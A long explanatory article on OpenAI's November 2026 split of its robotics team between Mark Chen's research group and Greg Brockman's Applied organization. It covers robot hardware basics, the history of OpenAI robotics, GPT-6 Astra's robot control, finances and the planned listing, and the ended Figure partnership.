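# OpenAI's robot hardware after its engineers moved into Greg Brockman's Applied organization in November 2026

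## The November 2026 reorganization and the team it divided

OpenAI is developing a humanoid robot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in public for the first time in 2027. The company began robotics research in 2016, stopped in 2020 and built a new team a few years later. On 13 November 2026, Fortune published *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, in which Shao (2026) reported that OpenAI had broken up this second team and moved its members to other parts of the company. OpenAI confirmed the change to Fortune.

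The robotics researchers joined OpenAI's main research team, under Chief Research Officer Mark Chen. The "applied robotics and hardware teams", in Shao's wording, joined the Applied organization, which turns OpenAI's models into products, under Greg Brockman, a cofounder and the company's president. A spokesperson told Fortune that robotics remained a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision and that the change would speed up the work. The company's reason was that its general-purpose models, which it trains for language, code and images rather than for robots, had turned out to be able to control robots directly. This explains the researchers' move better than it explains the hardware engineers' move to Applied.

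The decision seems to have come at short notice. OpenAI had booked a booth that week at CoRL, a leading academic robotics conference in Austin, and Shao found it empty. Much else about the move is still unknown. A day after the news, OpenAI had not said how it would divide budget, staff and computing power, or whether the move would affect its data-collection laboratory and its prototype, according to *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a report by the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网). David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on the social network X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 jobs were open, but he did not answer a user who asked whether OpenAI really meant to put GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, in charge of physical control (钟, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, 2026).

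### From Altman's line to Brockman's

Before the change, robotics seems to have reported directly to Altman. On 4 May 2026, Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had rejected the idea of spinning off robotics and consumer hardware as separate companies. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the two divisions answered directly to Altman rather than to the broader organization, and people inside OpenAI likened them to independent startups under its roof. MT Newswires' *OpenAI Discussed Spinoff of Robotics, Consumer-Hardware Divisions* (2026), a wire item on the same report, also includes the startup comparison but does not mention that the divisions answered to Altman.

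An August 2025 article in The Verge, reproduced by techyes, fits this account less well. It listed the people it expected to report directly to Altman, and none of them represented robotics. They were Brockman, Chen, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, head of safety Johannes Heidecke, and Peter Welinder, vice president for consumer hardware. In the article, Altman described OpenAI as four companies in one, the fourth being "all of the new stuff", including robots and devices, and said he could not run all four. Robotics may have come directly under him only later, or the list may have been incomplete.

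It is harder to tell whether the arrangement of May 2026 lasted until November. Brockman's responsibilities grew quickly in those months; The Decoder reported in May that he had officially taken over product strategy. In August the reporter Hayden Field went through Brockman's responsibilities in an interview, The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Field's long list included neither robotics nor consumer hardware, which suggests both were still outside his remit in late summer. The evidence is thin, though, because Field was speaking conversationally and also said that Brockman controlled all four "arms" of the company. With no sign of an earlier change, robotics most likely moved in November from Altman's reporting line to Brockman's and Chen's, but no one at OpenAI has confirmed that it was under Altman until then.

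If this is right, the hardware engineers gained at least one manager between themselves and the chief executive. Brockman reports to Altman, according to the notes on The Information's chart of OpenAI's leadership, last updated on 16 July 2026. If Chen does too, as The Verge expected in 2025, the two halves of the old team now have no common superior below Altman. Suppose the researchers want a hand with fewer joints because their model handles it better, but the engineers have already ordered parts for one with more. A single team could settle that internally, but the two groups would now have to agree across two organizations or take the matter to Altman.

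### Which hardware moved

The phrase "applied robotics and hardware teams" may refer only to the people who build robots and get them working, all of them from the former robotics team. Or "hardware teams" may also include people working on OpenAI's other hardware. City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea* mentions the startup of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, which OpenAI bought for $6.5 billion to make a consumer device, and partnerships to develop custom AI chips. OpenAI has sometimes treated these lines of work as one. In January 2026 it asked American manufacturers for proposals covering consumer devices, robotics and data centers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026).

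Foreign news outlets translated the wording of Fortune's story differently. *OpenAI распустила команду робототехники и сделала ставку на GPT* (2026), in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, refers to specialists in hardware and applied robotics. 钟 refers to two teams, one for applied robotics and one for hardware. 凤凰网 uses something like "robot application and hardware staff", which suggests robot hardware only. These differences are translators' choices, as none of the three cites a clarification from OpenAI, and Fortune's sentence remains the only first-hand wording.

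The narrower meaning is more probable. The sentence in Fortune describes what happened to a robotics team, and that team was looking for its own hardware people. On 31 May 2026, Altman advertised for hardware, operations, systems and machine-learning engineers to "program and manufacture robots", as quoted in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026). Consumer hardware, by contrast, had its own vice president in 2025, and a transfer of the Ive device to Brockman would have been a large story.

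If all of OpenAI's hardware went to Brockman, the robot engineers moved as part of a general reorganization of the company. If only the robot engineers moved and the consumer device stayed with Altman, OpenAI treated two previously parallel divisions differently, and robotics stopped reporting directly to the chief executive.

### The parts of a robot

The transferred engineers' work is easiest to explain with a single task, such as a robot arm putting a slice of bread into a toaster.

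An actuator moves each joint of the arm. It is usually a single housing that contains a motor, gears, sensors and drive electronics. Electric motors turn fast but with little force, so the gears reduce the speed and increase the force. Sensors in the joint measure its angle and often the load on it. Cameras show the bread and the slot, and some robots also have touch sensors in the fingers. An onboard computer collects these readings.

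That computer also runs the control loop, in which the robot reads its sensors, compares each joint's position with its target, and corrects the current to the motors. Robots often repeat this hundreds of times a second. At 500 cycles a second, each cycle lasts two milliseconds. When the bread catches on the rim of the toaster, the load on the joints rises, and the loop can reduce the current within a few cycles, before the bread tears or the gripper bends.

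The loop only carries out movements it receives from elsewhere. In most current systems, they come from a robot policy, a model trained to turn camera images and joint readings into movements. A policy typically runs more slowly than the loop and passes it a short stretch of motion at a time, such as moving slightly left, moving down or opening the gripper. A general-purpose model can set the order of the steps for the policy, or it can replace the policy and issue the movements itself.

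The second arrangement has excited people at OpenAI, but its obvious weakness is speed. 凤凰网 points out that a simulator can pause while a large model computes its next move, whereas a conveyor belt keeps going. Коммерсантъ adds that a model in a distant data center needs a permanent internet connection, while a small specialized one can run on the robot's own computer. The designers of the onboard computer therefore need to know fairly early which kind of model will drive the robot. At OpenAI, the people who would know now work for Chen, while the people who presumably design the computer work for Brockman.

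Policies learn largely from examples, many of which come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. According to 凤凰网's account of a Business Insider investigation, workers at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory hold 3D-printed GELLO controllers. Each is a small copy of the robot arm with sensors in its joints. When the worker bends the copy, a full-size arm made by Franka follows, and cameras record the scene. Each recording pairs the footage with the movements the worker made the arm perform, and training teaches the policy to predict those movements from the footage. The staff began with tasks like dropping rubber ducks into cups and went on to folding laundry and loading a toaster.

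Collecting training data for robots is slow because somebody has to perform every movement, on equipment that wears out, whereas the text for a language model already exists on the internet. This difference in available data was also a major reason OpenAI's first attempt at robots ended.

### Two attempts at robotics, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI's first robotics effort began soon after the company was founded. A 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history of the effort for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. OpenAI hoped to overcome the shortage of recordings with simulation, where a program can run many trials at once without breaking anything. It released Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and in 2017 released Roboschool, a robot simulator.

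The best-known result was Dactyl, a robot hand. In 2018 it learned to turn a block to a required orientation, and in October 2019 OpenAI showed it manipulating a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained its policy only in simulation. The researchers kept changing the simulated physics, such as friction and the weight of objects, so that the real world would be one more variation. The hand kept working, with some fumbling, when they put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe. 宋 notes that a separate algorithm worked out how to solve the cube and the policy controlled the finger movements, a distinction that admirers of the video tended to miss.

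OpenAI stopped this work in 2020, but outsiders learned of it only in July 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes his explanation. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach to robotics, but he thought it lacked "some components" needed to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth, which had been OpenAI's stated goal since its founding. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. OpenAI would instead focus on areas with enough training data. Zaremba said a return to robotics would require video models powerful enough to support robot training, and that such models need far more computing power than text models.

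For some years afterwards, OpenAI left building robots to other companies. It led a funding round for the Norwegian robot maker 1X in 2023. In 2024 it invested in the American startup Figure and agreed to develop models for Figure's humanoids, but Figure ended the partnership in February 2025.

By then OpenAI was forming a second robotics team of its own. Shao dates the rebuilding to 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates it to January 2025. Both could be right if the team began hiring in 2024 and started work in 2025. In November 2024 Caitlin Kalinowski, an engineer who had worked on hardware at Apple and on Meta's Orion glasses, joined to lead robotics and consumer hardware. Early in 2025, 宋 writes, the job advertisements began to mention sensors and mechanical structures, a sign that OpenAI now wanted to build the robot's body as well as the model. Kalinowski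 resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Two months later, the Journal reported that the two divisions she had been hired to lead answered directly to Altman. Her departure may be the reason, though Welinder's place on the 2025 list suggests that consumer hardware already reported to him.

The team also had roots in research. Aditya Ramesh led a program at OpenAI on world simulation, which worked on models that predict how a scene will develop. The program took in the staff of the video generator Sora after OpenAI shut down the Sora app. Altman wrote in May 2026 that the robotics team had grown out of Ramesh's program over the previous year. Zaremba's 2021 condition had in a sense been met, and OpenAI returned to robots partly through video models.

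How Kalinowski's engineers and Ramesh's researchers came to form one team is unclear from these accounts, but the November 2026 split looks much like the earlier division between the two groups. Those whose work came out of model research returned to research, while the people who build things went elsewhere.

Altman's statement about Ramesh's program came in the hiring post of 31 May 2026, where many readers first saw the name OpenAI Robotics. The post said the robots would at first help skilled workers build infrastructure, and that in the long run everyone would have a personal robot. It also described the team as having developed over the preceding year. A chronology in 宋's article has Kalinowski in charge of robotics from November 2024, which would make the team about two years old when OpenAI dissolved it, with a working laboratory and a humanoid in development. The same article opens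 with a figure that circulated after the news in November, that the team had lasted only 166 days. That figure counts from the hiring post to 13 November and leaves out the time the team existed before the post.

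## OpenAI's case that the move speeds up robotics

OpenAI presents the reorganization as a faster route to general-purpose robots. Its spokesperson told Shao that the company still intended to bring such robots into the world, and that breaking up the team showed commitment to robotics rather than a retreat from it. According to 钟, OpenAI also said it now expects to reach general embodied AI (AI that can act through many kinds of physical machines) sooner with the researchers on other teams.

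Shao paraphrases the spokesperson on these points, so OpenAI's exact words are unknown, and later coverage treats some of Fortune's own commentary as the company's position. Fortune itself described the move as part of a bet spreading through the AI industry, added that success would make separate teams for robot "brains" unnecessary, and made the remarks about OpenAI's losses. Shao does not attribute the statement that the discovery of what general-purpose models can do with robots motivated OpenAI to disband the team. It directly follows a paraphrase of the spokesperson and probably summarizes the same answer.

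At least one OpenAI employee, Michelle Fradin, disputed the word "disbanded", replying on X that the research had been "merged". David Schnurr made a similar point in his reply about the 15 open jobs. 钟 compares that number with the more than 800 jobs OpenAI was advertising, which puts robotics at under 2% of the total. Both replies came from individual employees, and OpenAI seems to have published nothing further about the move by early December.

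### From video models to GPT-6 Astra

At the start of 2026, the spokesperson said, OpenAI's researchers assumed that the best way forward in robotics was to build on video models such as Sora, a plan the company has since changed. To produce a convincing clip of a glass tipping off a table, a video model needs some implicit representation of how glass falls and water spreads. A robot needs much the same representation to predict the effects of its own movements.

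According to 宋's more detailed account, the robotics team's roadmap from early 2026 was to have video models acquire physical intuition first, then distill it into a robot policy. Distillation means training a second model, usually smaller and faster, to reproduce what a larger model can do. 宋 gives no source for the roadmap, but it is consistent with the spokesperson's statement and with the team's origins in Aditya Ramesh's work on world simulation. It would also explain why OpenAI wanted a separate team, since somebody with robots, recordings and knowledge of both would have to turn the video model into a policy.

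General-purpose models looked less promising at the time because they had mostly been good at planning. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a system Google released in 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the robot. In 2023 Google researchers made RT-2 by training a model that already handled text and images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 could control a robot directly by outputting the position and rotation of its gripper as a series of numbers, but it needed many robot recordings, and the biggest version managed only one to three commands a second.

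OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted it for work on computers. The demonstrations included 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and this spatial skill led people to try the model on robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. It took five attempts, and Williams calls the results astonishingly good. Other people soon used the model for their own demonstrations, from slicing cucumbers to driving a car around a parking lot. Roboticists were surprised that Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, because earlier general-purpose models had relied on a specialized model for this.

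Some support for OpenAI's account comes from outside the company. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that his company had connected GPT-6 to its robots and that the results were better than expected. Ten days later he showed a Unitree robot painting a picture, changing colors and rinsing its brush, and said that nobody had trained it specifically for the task, as 凤凰网 reports. Wang is not a neutral witness, because he sells robot hardware and benefits if anyone can buy good software to control it. But Nvidia researchers also found that, in a simulated test, an agent running Astra succeeded more often than the best specialized policy on the same leaderboard.

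If a general-purpose model can already do this, the intermediate work on video models and distillation may be unnecessary. 宋 concludes that OpenAI skipped that work, and sees the reorganization as bringing robotics back into the company's main line of work. The researchers would then be most useful where OpenAI trains its main models. A robotics team that receives a finished model can adapt it but has little say over what went into it. Inside the main research team, the same people could, for example, ask for training material on contact and force or add robot tasks to the tests a new model has to pass.

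Anthropic's results from the same week strengthen this argument. On 9 November it published a simulated robot test in which its new general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored more than twice as high as the previous version, according to 凤凰网. It is unclear from that account what Anthropic changed, but two possible explanations both support putting OpenAI's researchers with the main models. If the improvement was a by-product of better general training, a stand-alone robotics team would struggle to keep up with it. If it came from including robot tasks in the training, that is a reason to have roboticists work next to the people who train the model.

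Altman's remarks also support this case. In *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, Parvez (2026) reports him saying in October that a robot's "brain" is harder to create than the robot itself. Someone who believes this would want to give the brain the company's best researchers and the largest share of its computing power, and at OpenAI both probably go to the main models.

The timing mostly fits the spokesperson's account that a better method replaced an older one. News of the reorganization came ten weeks after Astra's release, and a surprise of this kind would explain why OpenAI booked a conference booth and then left it empty. But Sora's position had weakened well before Astra came out. OpenAI had shut down the Sora app by the end of May, and Shao lists Sora among the projects the company dropped to free computing power for more profitable work. Sora's staff joined Ramesh's program, so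 the research into video models may have continued for a while. Still, the spokesperson's account leaves out that OpenAI had other reasons to spend less on the older method.

### Robotics as an application of general intelligence

Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, had heard about the reorganization before Fortune published it. He told Shao that he would interpret it as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". In his reading, the company now treats robots as an application of general intelligence, just as one model can power tools for programmers, lawyers and bankers.

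Shao writes that OpenAI "seemed to confirm" this view, but the spokesperson reportedly said only that general-purpose models can be applied directly to robots. A company could believe that and still think robots need their own training data, their own fast policies and a good deal of separate research. Others also repeated the claim with more certainty. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an "internal bet" that robotics is no longer a distinct machine-learning problem. This is roughly Shi's view, but the article doesn't present it as an interpretation.

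Roboticists disagree about this view. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra had shocked people in the field but was not very useful at present, because it stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. The practitioners who spoke to 宋 were more skeptical. They thought GPT had shown that language models can help with robotics, but that this was a long way from replacing models built for robots.

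Google also has a leading general-purpose model and could have made the same bet as OpenAI. Three days before the news about OpenAI, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which Apollo 2, a humanoid, sorted metal parts at two Mercedes-Benz factories. According to 凤凰网, one model followed the production process and judged the task's progress, while another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Google's use of a separate model trained on robot movements for real factory work counts against the idea that robotics has stopped being a special problem, at least for now.

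It counts less against moving the researchers. In the same project, Google used its general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to help build simulated environments and analyze failures. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra similarly, to generate simulations and training data, whether or not such models ever control robots. Working next to the main models could therefore speed up OpenAI's robotics research even if Astra never controls a finished robot.

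### The engineers who went to Applied

The explanation applies much less to hardware than to research. The sentence in Fortune about OpenAI's motive mentions only the researchers, who moved to teams working on more general models. Fradin's "merged" also referred to research. A robot controlled by Astra needs motors, gears and joint sensors just as one controlled by a specialized policy does, so changing the model is not a reason to give an engineer who designs gearboxes a new manager.

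Shi's comparison with coding tools suggests a possible reason. OpenAI's researchers train a model, and its product staff turn the model into something a programmer can use. If a robot is one more application, Chen's researchers would supply its intelligence and Brockman's organization would supply the product, including the robot's body. OpenAI's hiring gives this some support. *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (小波, 2026) reports that by September the company was advertising for a robotics supply-chain manager and a commercial lawyer for the robot business, jobs that usually involve preparing to make and sell something.

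Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors gather physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce, O'Shei reports. An organization that deals with customers is better placed than a research team to get robots onto those floors. If OpenAI wants such data for its next models, putting the hardware engineers in Applied might also help it get that data sooner.

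Both reasons are reconstructions, and OpenAI is not known to have given either. They also fit a later stage of the work better than the present one. A company can release a coding tool soon after the model is ready and change it every week, but it has to choose a robot's gears and motors long before the robot goes on sale and cannot easily change them afterwards. OpenAI has not yet shown its humanoid in public. At this stage, the engineers probably benefit more from close contact with researchers than with sales staff, and the reorganization brought them closer to the sales staff at some cost to their contact with researchers. OpenAI may have moved them to Applied simply because it was the obvious place for anyone who was not a researcher.

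About 100 people were working at OpenAI's data-collection laboratory in San Francisco at the start of 2026, mainly to produce training data for robot policies. If general-purpose models don't need such training, the laboratory loses part of its original purpose. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI could use the laboratory and its hardware to test the main models on real robots, which seems sensible. The researchers would then need the laboratory regularly, but OpenAI has not said whether it now belongs to Chen's side or Brockman's.

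The division of staff, budget and computing power is also still unknown. OpenAI has not named a head of robot hardware since Kalinowski resigned, and it has not said who decides when the researchers and the engineers disagree. It has given no date for a product and has not said whether a general-purpose model will control the first one. Companies rarely publish several of these details, and silence about a budget is weak evidence that the budget is small. But judging whether the move speeds up robotics requires a schedule for comparison, and the only public date is Altman's 2027 demonstration, which he announced before the reorganization and OpenAI has not brought forward.

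## The case that robotics has lost priority and independence

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI could no longer justify robotics as a business of its own. In late 2025 Altman was considering making it a separate company, but a year later it no longer had its own team. The robotics group had an expensive laboratory and no revenue, and news of its break-up came three days after OpenAI had reviewed another loss-making quarter with investors, ahead of a possible stock-market listing in 2027. 宋 thinks that progress in general-purpose models gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider the team, and that rising spending made the decision urgent. Nobody has published direct evidence that cost was the motive, so the case is circumstantial, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

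### Losses and the planned listing

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, although the two companies count revenue differently. Investors who compare them will probably question any OpenAI project that costs money without producing sales.

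OpenAI's total loss grew, but it shrank relative to revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) puts the loss at $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. The company was also still raising money in November, reportedly $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI has been moving closer to a public listing, though without a fixed date. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed draft papers confidentially in June and warned that it might wait, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has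 been pushed to 2027* (2026) quotes Altman calling September an "ill-advised moment" to list. Nine days before the robotics news, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 and that most of its revenue came from business customers, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Shao gives a more precise date, "early 2027", but only as a possibility.

Robotics was growing more expensive. 凤凰网 reports that the San Francisco laboratory had more than quadrupled in size since work on it began in February 2025, that its data collectors worked in three shifts, and that OpenAI was planning a second site. In September, some robotics jobs had base salaries of up to $500,000.

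These sums are still small next to the loss. OpenAI has not published a robotics budget, but if the effort employed 300 people at a total cost of $1 million each, which is probably too high for data collectors, it would cost $300 million a year, less than 1% of a loss running at about $44 billion a year. Shao also reports that staff were reassigned rather than laid off, so the move itself may have saved hardly any wages.

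Computing power is a more plausible source of savings. Figure, OpenAI's former partner, has arranged to use up to 100,000 graphics processors to train its robot models, according to 宋. To keep up, a stand-alone team at OpenAI would have had to ask for a similar number, at a company that had already closed products for lack of chips. If Astra can do much of the same work, OpenAI is paying for that training anyway. The technical case for the reorganization is then also a case for saving money, and OpenAI could sincerely believe both.

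The hardware engineers have yet to reach the expensive stage, which is turning a prototype into a product. A workshop and a few dozen people are enough to build a prototype, but a product also needs tooling, suppliers, stocks of parts and somebody to repair broken robots. OpenAI would have to commit to much of this at about the time it hopes to sell its shares. Cost pressure doesn't explain the November 2026 move well, but it is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI will spend heavily on manufacturing in 2027.

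### Who told OpenAI to drop its "side quests"

Shao writes that Altman told the company in 2025 to abandon "side quests". The phrase seems to be Fidji Simo's, who used it in March 2026 as OpenAI's chief executive of applications. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told a staff meeting, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, quoting the Wall Street Journal. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* also attributes the words to Simo and dates them to March. Martin Peers of The Information, which had reported on the meeting, dates the meeting to the week before 16 March.

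On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT while other projects, such as advertising and AI agents, waited, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) described the memo similarly. AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025), a brief summary of a later Journal article, adds that Altman told teams to pause side projects, including Sora, for eight weeks.

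Shao most likely confused the two episodes, which is easy to do because Simo also said in March that OpenAI was acting "as if it's a code red". The mistake then spread. 钟 repeats Fortune's version, and 宋 attributes the order to Altman in one passage and to Simo in another.

The correct version supports the sceptics' case better. Altman's code red was a temporary push for one product, and the accounts of it do not mention robotics. Simo announced a lasting preference for coding tools and business customers, and humanoid robots fit neither priority. Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) reports that Simo told staff that Altman and Mark Chen were deciding which areas to give less priority. Chen now manages the robotics researchers. Brockman, who manages the hardware engineers, took over the product organization when Simo went on medical leave the following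 month.

But robotics came through that review. The Information reported that Altman quickly denied rumors that OpenAI would close its hardware operation, though the rumors may have concerned the consumer device more than the robots. At the end of May he was advertising for people to build robots, which suggests he had not just marked the project for closure. If robotics became a side quest, it did so between June and November, and no one has reported a new instruction from those months.

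### Sora as a precedent

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026, about a week after the press reported Simo's remarks. The video app had once topped Apple's download chart, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and it was using a lot of computing power. Closing it also ended an agreement under which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The closure showed that OpenAI would drop a famous project at considerable cost. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) interpreted it as preparation for a listing, since Sora lost money and brought copyright risks.

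In March 2026, OpenAI considered robotics important enough to assign it researchers from Sora, a project it had closed. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying they would continue "to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics". Less than eight months later, OpenAI was moving people off the robotics team to work it considered more important. In 宋's view, OpenAI habitually absorbs a separate team, however promising it looked, once it decides that its general models will soon be able to do the same work.

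The comparison with Sora has limits. OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, which was a public product, but it has made no such announcement about the humanoid and denies that it is retreating. Ending Sora presumably also freed the chips that generated videos for its users, while the humanoid is not yet on sale and has no such users.

The precedent is more worrying for the engineers than for the researchers, though. People who trained video models can train other models, so OpenAI can keep its robotics researchers busy if the humanoid loses priority. It probably can't do the same for the engineers building the robot, because people who design actuators have few other places to go in an organization that mostly makes software. Even the consumer device has little use for their work on joints.

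### The rejected spin-off

The best evidence that robotics has lost independence is that Altman once wanted to give it much more. In late 2025 he discussed making robotics and consumer hardware separate companies, which could have raised outside investment and run themselves more freely. OpenAI rejected the plan, partly because it concluded that it would probably have to keep both companies on its own balance sheet, according to Quartz, citing the Journal.

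The difficulty is an accounting rule called consolidation, under which a company that controls another must add all of the other's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. Suppose OpenAI's software business loses $10 billion in a year and robotics, which sells nothing, loses another $1 billion. OpenAI turns robotics into a company and sells 40% of it to investors for $2 billion. Because OpenAI still controls the new company, it still reports an operating loss of $11 billion, which is the figure in the headlines. Lower down in its accounts, OpenAI assigns $400 million of that loss to the outside investors.

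To report a loss of $10 billion, OpenAI would have to give up control of the robot company. If it kept a 30% stake without control, it would normally report its $300 million share of the robot company's loss as a separate item. But selling most of the shares might not be enough. US rules presume that whoever holds a majority of the votes has control, according to Deloitte's guide to consolidation, but they also apply a second test to some companies that depend on others. That test, as published by PwC, depends on who directs the activities that matter most to the company's results and who could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. A young robot maker that relied on OpenAI for its models, its engineers and part of its money could well not count as independent.

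City AM concludes that consolidation removed the key benefit of a break-up. This is right if the aim was to show investors a software business without the robots' losses. The robot company would still have had the $2 billion in the example to spend on motors and salaries. Since OpenAI gave up the idea anyway, it may have cared a good deal about how its accounts looked before a listing, or it may have had other objections that no one has reported.

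The episode is weaker evidence of low priority. Jin reported that the purpose was to give the two divisions more room to grow, and executives do not usually seek new investors for a business they intend to close. OpenAI might also return to the idea in a form modeled on Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, although no talks were under way in May 2026. Alphabet still includes its experimental businesses in its consolidated results, but it reports their losses separately, so investors can judge the search business without them.

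The November reorganization makes it harder to spin off robotics, because OpenAI would first have to collect the staff from two organizations. Their costs are also now part of two much larger budgets, which makes it harder for a finance department to single them out for cuts but lets a manager shift the money to something else without outsiders noticing.

If robotics reported directly to Altman until November, it may have lost that line simply because he is handing over whatever he has no time for. On the day OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it moved safety from Altman to Chen and security from Altman to Brockman so that Altman could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centers, according to The Information's account in Axios. Robotics has now gone to the same two men. A project that needs years of patient spending is still worse off without the regular attention of the person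 who raises the money, though the move is no sign that OpenAI will close it.

### The empty booth

OpenAI was still on the CoRL floor plan when Shao found its booth empty, and users on X also wondered about the absence, 钟 notes. Companies go to such conferences largely to recruit. Astra was a main topic among roboticists that autumn and OpenAI had robotics jobs open, so it should have had good reason to send someone.

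OpenAI might have left the booth empty even if it wants to build robots as much as before. The staff who would have stood there had just received new managers, or were about to, and candidates would have asked whom they would be working for. Either an unannounced reorganization or a decision to do less would explain the empty booth, so it is poor evidence of a retreat.

### Telling a wind-down from a transfer

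OpenAI stopped its robotics work in 2020, but this time it has given the robotics staff new managers and is still hiring. That rules out an immediate closure, but OpenAI could still close the project slowly by keeping it in name, not replacing engineers who leave, and letting deadlines slip.

The public demonstration planned for 2027 should be the most useful test, provided people check who made the robot, since the video might be equally impressive with another company's hardware. A humanoid designed by OpenAI and controlled by its general-purpose model would show that the hardware work really did move to Applied. If the same model controls a robot bought from Unitree or another manufacturer, the research has survived, but OpenAI has probably given up on its own machine.

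Other signs should appear earlier. If Brockman means to finish the project, it needs a head of robot hardware with the authority to place orders, and contracts for parts that take many months to make. If senior mechanical engineers leave and OpenAI does not replace them, that would suggest robotics has lost priority, particularly if several join the same competitor. Cuts at the data-collection laboratory would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI may only need fewer recordings.

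OpenAI's public listing may partly settle whether robotics has lost priority. Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, it has to publish a filing that describes its business and main risks. A company that expects to manufacture humanoids would have to warn investors about suppliers, injuries and production costs. If the filing mentions robots only in a sentence about long-term research, the hardware engineers will have good reason to worry that their work is no longer a priority.

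## The case that a robot's body and its AI must be built together

On a third view of the November reorganization, OpenAI may have made a mistake even if it is sincere about robotics and spends generously on it. The end of the stand-alone team matters less, on this view, than how OpenAI divided it, with the people who train the AI under Chen and the people who build the body under Brockman. A robot policy learns from what the robot's motors and cameras record, so each group's decisions change the other's work, sometimes from one day to the next.

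Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive of Figure, made this argument in 2025, before the reorganization, to explain why his company no longer wanted OpenAI's models.

### Figure's year with OpenAI

Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 from investors including OpenAI's startup fund, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Jeff Bezos. OpenAI also agreed to build specialized AI models for Figure's humanoids. Fortune (2024) expected these models to draw on GPT, the image generator DALL-E and Sora. Figure said the models would let its robots "process and reason from language" and bring commercial use closer. The company had just agreed to put robots to work at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

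OpenAI and Figure showed a robot 13 days after signing their contract, according to *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The robot answered a person's questions, identified things on a table, handed over an apple and tidied away dishes. According to 宋, OpenAI supplied the model and Figure connected it to the body. Thirteen days is very little time to train anything new, so the demonstration probably relied on models OpenAI already had or on work that began before the contract. By August a second robot, Figure 02, was using OpenAI's models to hold conversations and interpret images from its cameras.

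Adcock ended the partnership in February 2025. He told TechCrunch that a company has to build its own robot AI to make robots work at scale in the real world, and that Figure couldn't outsource its AI any more than it could outsource its hardware. Figure then released its own model, Helix. Within days Adcock gave a rather different reason on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025). He wrote that language models were becoming interchangeable and were now "the smallest piece of the puzzle", while models that could control a robot at high speed were much harder to design.

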